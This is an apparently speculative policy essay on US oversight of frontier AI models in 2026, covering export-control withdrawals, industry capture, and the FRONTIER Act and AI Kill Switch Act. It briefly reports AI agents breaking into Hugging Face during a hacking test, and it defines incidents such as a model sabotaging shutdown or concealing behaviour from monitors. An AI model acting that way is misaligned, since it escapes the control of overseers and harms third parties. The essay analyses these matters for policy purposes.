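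That last group got what it wanted, and its success is the best evidence of capture in the episode. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, so it gains when more companies can build models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting, which Nvidia's staff attended. The framework then exempted open models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterward.

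Still, Huang may not have changed anyone's mind. The administration had promoted open models in its AI Action Plan a year earlier, partly so that foreign companies would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. A voluntary American review also wouldn't reach the Chinese developers that worried officials most. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering bringing open models into the framework.

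Choosing which companies to review, instead of which models, would distribute the burdens differently. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended this, arguing that a system's abilities come from its computing power and surrounding software as well as from the model. A small company would know in advance that it was exempt, but officials would have no reason to examine it if it built something dangerous.

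### Trusted partners and the Accord

The companies that receive a model early may gain more from a review than the developer does. If only one of two competing computer security firms has the new model for a fortnight, it can find flaws the other misses and tell customers so. The June order gives no criteria for choosing these "trusted partners". Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed this and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to be chosen.

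Officials did not publish their criteria for approving the first users of GPT-5.6 or the names of anyone they turned down. Without both, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was approved for the systems it protects or for its connections. Officials may still have chosen well. A sensible list would favour companies that run power grids or write software that millions of people use, and many of those are large. The criteria were little clearer in August, when Axios reported that it was uncertain even whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

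This kind of unequal access existed before officials got involved. When Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos in April, its coalition included Amazon and Google, which Lyons (2026) notes approvingly in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Government involvement could make the choice fairer if officials published a rule that let a rural hospital group or a small maker of industrial controls apply for access.

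The Accord's membership only partly overlaps with the group of frontier developers. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which both build large models, did not. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start" and said the whole industry could join, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The promised audits and board committees cost the six signatories very little compared with their revenue. If the White House made the terms binding on everyone, they would be a much heavier burden for a company with 40 staff.

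Companies sometimes volunteer for a mild rule to avoid a strict one, and the Accord could be an example. Showing this would require evidence that officials had planned something stricter and dropped it in return. The administration had disclaimed compulsory licensing since June, so the companies had no obvious threat of that kind to avert at the federal level.

### People who moved, and people with access

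Several of the administration's AI officials came from the technology industry or later joined it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as key architects of the administration's early policy. By mid-June, Sacks had moved to an advisory council and Krishnan was about to leave. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Dean Ball left the White House for a think tank and then joined OpenAI.

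Such moves can make officials sympathetic to former colleagues or future employers. The timing in 2026 is suggestive, because the government took its harshest step, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Sacks and Krishnan were giving up their influence and Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were gaining it. But Mythos had alarmed people throughout the government by then, and that may have changed the policy whoever was in charge. Axios also reported that the planned exit of the National Cyber Director's head of policy would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Most people with that expertise work for the companies, so requiring a year or two between reviewing a company's models and working for it would do less damage than refusing to hire from industry.

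Access to senior officials mattered more directly. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and sells its models, so it is unlikely to have been trying to harm the company, though it also develops models of its own. A small security firm that had found the same jailbreak would probably have reported it to CAISI, the government's testing office, and waited. Axios also described a worsening clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over who should lead. When officials disagree and no rule establishes who decides, a well-connected company can take its case to whichever official is more sympathetic.

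Political support seems to have helped OpenAI less than one might expect. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. in 2025, but officials still held back OpenAI's model. Anthropic, which had a public quarrel with the administration, fared worse, but it had also released its model before the government objected.

### What companies gave up in other deals

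In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (May 2026), Loesel predicted that a government able to hold up a model would start to "extract concessions". It might first require a safeguard against cyberweapons, and later an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began in 2022 by requiring companies to register their algorithms. Regulators later withheld approval from AI services until they were satisfied with the services' ideology as well as their safety.

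China's government has far fewer checks on it than America's, and Loesel offered no American example. But US officials had made several deals in 2025 that fit the description. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's settlement.

| Company and date | What the government controlled | What the company gave | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, May 2025 | Permission to buy Frontier | An end to its diversity programmes | Verizon's letter and the FCC's decision |
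| Nvidia, August 2025 | Licences to sell H20 chips in China | 15% of the revenue, according to Trump | Statements by both sides, but no rule |
| Pfizer, September 2025 | Tariffs on imported medicines | Lower prices and $70 billion of American investment | Announcements; the terms are confidential |
| EMD Serono, October 2025 | Tariffs, and a fast review of a fertility drug | Lower prices for fertility drugs | Announcements |
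| Eli Lilly, November 2025 | Tariffs, and a fast review of a weight-loss pill | Lower prices for weight-loss drugs | Announcements |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Export controls on two models | A new safeguard, reports of misuse, cooperation on releases, computing power | Quotations from letters, and Anthropic's own list |

The Verizon case is the most clearly documented. Verizon needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval to buy Frontier, a broadband company, for $20 billion. In March 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told Bloomberg that companies wanting the agency's approval should "get busy" ending what he considered discriminatory diversity programmes. On 15 May Verizon wrote to Carr promising to end its diversity programmes, and the FCC approved the purchase the next day. T-Mobile sent a similar letter that July, days before the FCC approved its purchase of most of UScellular.

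Carr argues in defence that a company that discriminates doesn't serve the public interest, which is the legal test for such a purchase. The FCC has rules on equal employment, but it did not charge Verizon with breaking one, and the programmes had no bearing on the quality or price of broadband for Frontier's customers. Many companies that weren't seeking regulatory approval dropped diversity programmes in 2025, so Verizon might eventually have done so anyway. But the letter's date and addressee are hard to explain except as part of a trade. Dropping the programmes also caused Verizon trouble in California, where the utilities commission encourages companies to buy from suppliers owned by women and minorities. The commission questioned the change and did not approve the purchase until January 2026.

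The drug companies' deals started with letters Trump sent to 17 manufacturers in July 2025. He asked for prices as low as those in other rich countries and threatened to use "every tool in our arsenal" against companies that refused. In September he announced a 100% tariff on imported branded drugs. Five days later Pfizer agreed to cut some prices and said it would be exempt from the tariffs for three years if it invested more in American factories. By mid-January 2026, 16 of the 17 companies had made deals.

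Some of them also got faster reviews through the FDA's national priority vouchers, which the agency created in June 2025. It later listed affordability among the grounds for giving one. Three of the first 15 vouchers went to drugs whose makers announced price deals on the same day, so a company could get a voucher without such a deal. The FDA can still reject a drug that has a voucher, but its reviewers have to judge, in a few weeks, a product that the president has already promoted at the White House. Studies of approvals near a deadline suggest that this is risky.

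These deals count as extraction because price is not part of the legal test for approving a drug, and the law behind the tariffs is meant to protect national security. The public may still have gained from them. Under the November deals, Medicare, the government's insurance for older people, was to pay $245 a month for leading weight-loss drugs, far below their list prices. The companies did not necessarily lose, either. Pfizer's shares rose almost 7% on the day of its deal, so investors evidently thought it had given up little in return for protection from the tariffs. Smaller manufacturers had not received one of Trump's letters and could not count on the same offer.

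Nvidia's deal is closest to the AI reviews because it involved the same department and the same export law. The Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, citing security. In August, Trump said the department would allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. If selling the chips to China was a security risk, the payment did not reduce it. The 2018 export Act also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the payment.

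In June 2026 Anthropic was dealing with the Commerce Department, which had recently used export licences to raise money. Most of what Anthropic is known to have promised, including the computing power, concerns the risk under review. Its offer of teams to work on "shared government priorities" is vague enough to cover almost anything, but Anthropic described its list of promises as partly a record of what it already did. Anthropic also kept its limits on military use and its lawsuits. It would presumably have dropped one or the other if officials had used the export controls to win the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. On the published evidence, the settlement was not extraction, though Commerce has never released all the terms.

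### Whether a standing procedure would be cleaner

Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, objects that formal licensing helps established companies too. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, and 20% for one with $50 million. Lyons recalls that economists were not very surprised when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Licensing may also push companies to make similar products, which gives them fewer ways to compete.

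Research on ordinary rulemaking supports the worry. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the Environmental Protection Agency published a draft, industry had contacted it informally about 84 times per rule on average, and public interest groups less than once. The FDA renegotiates the terms of its review fees with the drug industry every five years. Verizon's deal also went through a standing procedure, with a statute, a public file and a comment period, but the FCC could still ask for an unrelated concession because "the public interest" is such a broad standard. A rule for AI models would make such requests harder if it listed the grounds for refusal, but not if it told officials to serve the national interest.

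A crisis can also weaken an industry's influence. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies usually win when few people are paying attention and lose much of their advantage when voters care. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been losing its strictest provisions until Americans learned that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The alarm over Mythos may have had a similar effect. Two months later, an administration that had come into office opposing AI regulation took a leading company's products off the market. But the thalidomide crisis produced a statute that outlasted public attention, whereas companies that strike bargains during a crisis remain free to seek easier terms once attention fades.

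The administration could reply that it talked mostly to large developers because only they make the models at issue. This is a good answer to the complaint about who was consulted, but it doesn't explain the secrecy. The 2009 stress test covered only the largest American banks, but small banks could still read its method. More companies will also build models as capable as today's as computing gets cheaper. Semafor reported that at the August meeting where officials refused to publish the framework, they also told companies they would hold a public event to promote it.

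## Standing rules, and emergency powers written in advance

The White House has kept its framework secret, but the European Union, California, New York and China have published their rules for advanced models. Those rules suit an ordinary release better than an emergency, as one can see by imagining each authority in the Commerce Department's position in June 2026, faced with the jailbreak Amazon had reported in Fable 5.

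### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company has two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold for systemic risk. It must also test the model, partly by trying to break its safeguards. It must then reduce the risks it finds, as well as protect the weights and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and most other leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the day of release.

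Nobody has to approve that report before a model is released. Afterwards the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, require repairs, and have the model restricted or withdrawn. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act also leaves room for bargaining, since a company under investigation can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding by formal decision.

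In June 2026 the Commission could have done very little about Fable 5, because its powers to enforce these duties began only on 2 August. Even with those powers it would have moved slowly. The jailbreak had hurt nobody, so Anthropic would not have had to report it as a serious incident. The Commission might have heard about it from Amazon, or from the panel of 60 scientists whose appointment was reported that month in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It would then have had to test the model, hear from Anthropic and reach a decision. The Act sets no deadline for this and provides no faster procedure for emergencies. The delay would have spared Europeans a needless shutdown if Anthropic was right about the finding, but would have left a dangerous model on sale for weeks if American officials were right.

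### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report on that model's risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months it sends the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which the June order does not cover. The law does not let any official stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

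New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat offenders face fines of up to $3 million. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiators had that ban removed.

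Neither state could have taken Fable 5 off the market in June. California would have had Anthropic's launch report, which outsiders could have compared with what Amazon found. If Anthropic had exaggerated its safeguards, the attorney general could have sued, but any penalty would have come long after the danger had passed.

### China

China requires approval in practice. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. They submit their own safety assessment, details of their training data, lists of blocked keywords and banks of test questions. Provincial officials test the service before the national office decides.

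The official technical standard sets a pass mark, which American officials lacked in June. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

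A filing commonly takes months, and officials can delay a launch by not finishing the review. They can also suspend a service after it launches. If Fable had been a Chinese product, officials could have shut it down within hours of Amazon's call, and its developer would have had little hope of help from a court. But officials might not have found the jailbreak themselves, because much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, and Amazon's researchers had only asked the model to fix flaws in some software. The filing rule also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

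| Rules | What the company submits | Who judges it, and how fast | Can officials stop a release? | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of the model; a risk report | The AI Office, after release; no deadline | They can restrict or withdraw a model after release | Powers not yet in force; later, probably too slow |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and risk report; incident reports | Nobody approves them | No | Powerless to withdraw it |
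| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents in 72 hours | Nobody approves them | No | Not yet in force |
| China's filing rule | Safety assessment, data details, test questions | Provincial and national officials; often months | Yes, before and after | Fast to suspend, but the tests might have missed the flaw |

### The case against rules written in a crisis

Congress could write the missing power while its members still remember June. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued for two decades that soon after a crisis is a bad time to legislate. *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) describes how this happens in American financial law. After a crash, voters demand action before anyone understands what went wrong, so legislators adopt proposals that advocates had already written. The mistakes last because an American law is hard to repeal once the public has lost interest.

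Romano's best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. One section made listed companies assess their internal financial controls and pay an auditor to check the assessment. Regulators expected a typical company to spend about $91,000 a year on its own part of the work, but early surveys of large companies estimated the full cost in the millions. Congress did not permanently exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's check until 2010.

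To limit such damage, Romano proposed that crisis laws expire after a fixed period, such as five years, unless Congress reviewed and passed them again. By then legislators would have evidence about costs and results. The law professor John Coffee replied that an expiry date would mostly help the industry. He argued that ordinary investors can defeat the banks' lobbyists only while those investors are angry, and that five years later the lobbyists would be unopposed.

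Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge, who compiled a history of American financial statutes, questioned the belief that major financial laws come only from crises. Congress let banks expand across state lines in 1994 and merge with insurers and securities firms in 1999, without a panic prompting either change. Some economists blame the 1999 law for part of the 2008 financial crisis, so legislating in calm years doesn't guarantee good laws either.

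The AI bills of 2026 also have mixed origins. The main House bill borrows its computing threshold and its published safety frameworks from laws that predate the June withdrawal. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, already contained the bill's test for acceptable risk, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its dangers. Romano's warning applies much more to the bill's emergency power, which its sponsors published six weeks after Commerce's letter.

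Mark and Scher share a separate worry that AI will change too fast for any rule, even one Congress writes outside an emergency. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within five months, and an agency would struggle to finish one regulation in that time. This is a strong reason to keep test scores and lists of dangerous abilities out of a statute. Congress can still settle who decides, how long they may take, what they must write down and where a company can appeal, since none of that depends on how the next model works.

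### What Congress had in front of it

The 269-page draft of early June came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, and required leading developers to hire licensed auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

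Obernolte and Trahan then turned the safety part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, announced it on 23 July with four more sponsors, two from each party. Reps. Lieu and Moran, also from opposite parties, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. That bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

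Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July to make pre-release access compulsory. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. For a company earning $1 billion a week, the minimum fine would be less than a thousandth of its revenue. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs at dangerous tasks, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by training its model more efficiently.

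Two Senate efforts to regulate AI failed in September. Senators blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican John Kennedy, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). By 29 September, talks among a group of senators on a broader bill had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that bill as combining a legal duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

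Also on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and a single objection blocks such a request. Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to stay away until after the November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). At the White House that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

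A unanimous-consent request can fail even when most senators support the bill, so the September votes are weak evidence of what a majority would accept. Time is the more pressing obstacle, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### When officials may act

A statute that creates a standing emergency power can define what counts as a crisis, which would write Solomon and Zaring's distinction between a crisis and ordinary government into law. The two House bills define a crisis very differently.

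The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the homeland security secretary issue an order only after a "covered incident". The term includes a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Officials would find it hard to invent such an event, which protects companies from orders issued on a pretext. But the secretary could not have issued an order against Fable 5 in June, because researchers had only found a weakness and no incident had occurred.

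The definition also excludes anything that occurs during structured testing. That makes sense when a model misbehaves harmlessly in a laboratory exercise. In the summer of 2026, though, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during a British one. A company could argue that the bill covers neither incident. The bill's sponsors could fix this by excluding only events whose effects stay within the test.

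The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary act earlier, on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving help with a cyberweapon that "is not publicly available".

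Any argument about Fable would have centred on that phrase. Anthropic's main defence was that rival models could find the same software flaws, which seems to make the help publicly available. But the bill separately excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that Congress would not want one model's answers to excuse another's. Commerce and Anthropic could therefore each have cited the bill in support of their position. The sponsors should decide which reading they intend, because as models become more alike, this will often be the only point in dispute.

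The FRONTIER Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials may raise by regulation but not lower. The secretary would therefore have no emergency power over an equally dangerous model below the threshold, whereas Warner's definition could cover it.

### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 that evening with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The bill would normally have required him to warn Anthropic first and give it a chance to fix the problem. To skip the warning, he would have had to explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the restriction, and specify the repair if one could remove the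 risk.

Anthropic would then have known on the first evening whether Commerce wanted a better classifier, a list of approved customers or something else. Instead, it spent days in meetings finding out. As soon as the repair was ready, Anthropic could have applied to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had 14 days to answer. He would have had to lift the order once Anthropic met the stated conditions or the risk had passed.

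These requirements would also have narrowed the bargain, because the repair must relate to the risk. Lutnick could not have made ending the order depend on promises about future models or a supply of computing power. He could still have asked for them, and Anthropic might have agreed to stay on good terms.

Anthropic would have had little access to the courts at first. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and until Commerce issues a final order, a judge can hear little except a claim that the law is unconstitutional. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing within the department, where Lutnick would have had to show adequate evidence, but he could have chosen the hearing officer and taken 30 days to decide. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so the dispute could have ended before any judge reviewed it. A company losing $50 million a week would lose about $320 million over 45 days, so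 it would still have reason to make concessions worth up to about that much to end the order sooner.

Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that courts have required when officials must approve speech in advance: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A court might not apply them to AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, and courts relax the safeguards for rules that don't depend on what a speaker says. Still, they advise legislators to assume strong protection to avoid a lawsuit. Judged by these safeguards, the FRONTIER Act is good on standards, fair on speed and weak on early access to a judge.

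That weakness matters most if an official acts in bad faith. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A company making a similar complaint about a provisional order would be challenging how officials used the law, not the law itself, and might have to wait for the final order before going to court. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within ten days, while the order stays in force. Officials would object that judges know little about AI, but the judge would only need to check whether the written reasons match the evidence.

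### Reasons, equal treatment and disclosure

The secretary must set out the facts and main reasons for a final order in writing. If the secretary has published methods for measuring the danger, staff must also apply them and attach the result. But the bill's section on emergency orders doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, and a secretary who publishes none avoids the technical assessment. A deadline for publishing them would close that loophole.

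Neither House bill requires officials to treat similar models alike. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner for early access before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. An equal-treatment clause could require officials to check whether other models on sale pose the same risk, and either restrict those too or explain why they are treating them differently. Anthropic did roughly this check itself in June. Officials could do it after issuing a provisional order, so it need not delay the order.

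The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish its final orders, with secrets removed, and its decisions to lift orders. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Provisional orders would not be published when issued, and one that expired after 45 days might never be published. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to report to Congress and the company to tell its users about the order where it could.

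The Kill Switch Act usefully proposes preparing milder steps than a complete shutdown like Fable 5's. The bill would make large companies keep the ability to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and would have officials consider requiring a way to slow a model, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. With those tools ready, officials could have blocked suspicious users in June without cutting off hospitals.

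The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other action with that aim or effect. That right might cover a private request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, although a company that wants the officials' goodwill would seldom sue. The clause's larger weakness is that it depends on the official's stated grounds. In June Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary could write a similar letter under export law and say it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

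| Element | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Good: an imminent risk of defined harm, though only above 10²⁶ operations | Partial: hard to abuse, but only after an incident |
| Standard for lifting an order | Good: the order must state it | None |
| Time limit on orders | Good: 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Written reasons | Good for final orders, brief for provisional ones | Weak: an account to Congress |
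| Equal treatment | None | None |
| Disclosure | Partial: final orders and decisions to lift one | Weak: Congress and, where practicable, users |
| Court review | Partial: after the final order | Good: an appeals court, at once, but with no deadline to rule |
| Expiry of the power | None | None |

### Time limits and expiry

A time limit on each order makes officials justify it again with current facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and a first final order could together last 135 days. The commerce secretary could then renew the final order for 90 days at a time, making a new written finding for each renewal.

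Experience with other emergency powers suggests that renewal easily becomes a habit. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one about Iran every year since 1979. The bill requires a fresh finding, which is a stricter test than a president's notice because a court can examine it. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override an order. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, however, Congress can do so only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress would gain more from a rule that an order ends after, say, two renewals unless Congress votes to continue it.

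Some dangers take a long time to fix. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration used a standing emergency power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The agency acted three days after the second crash, later than China and the European Union, so having the power ready did not make it act quickly. Boeing's repairs then took 20 months. The agency published the changes it proposed to require and invited comments before letting the aircraft fly again. Under the FRONTIER Act's limits, a restriction that long would have needed about six renewals, a modest amount of paperwork given the danger.

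Neither House bill follows Romano's advice to put an expiry date on the law itself. Past expiry dates have worked unevenly. Congress made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent in 2006, and repeatedly extended three others, which lapsed in 2020. Coffee's fear that an industry would quietly let a law die is realistic for duties that cost companies money. The fear is less realistic for an emergency power over AI models, because the officials who hold the power will lobby to keep it.

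Congress could therefore let the emergency power expire after five years and keep the auditing and reporting duties permanent. It would also have to decide how long to block state rules. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risks, which makes it narrower than the three-year ban in the June draft, but it has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the ban's targets. If Congress later weakened the federal duties and left the ban in place, California could not require the incident reports it receives today.
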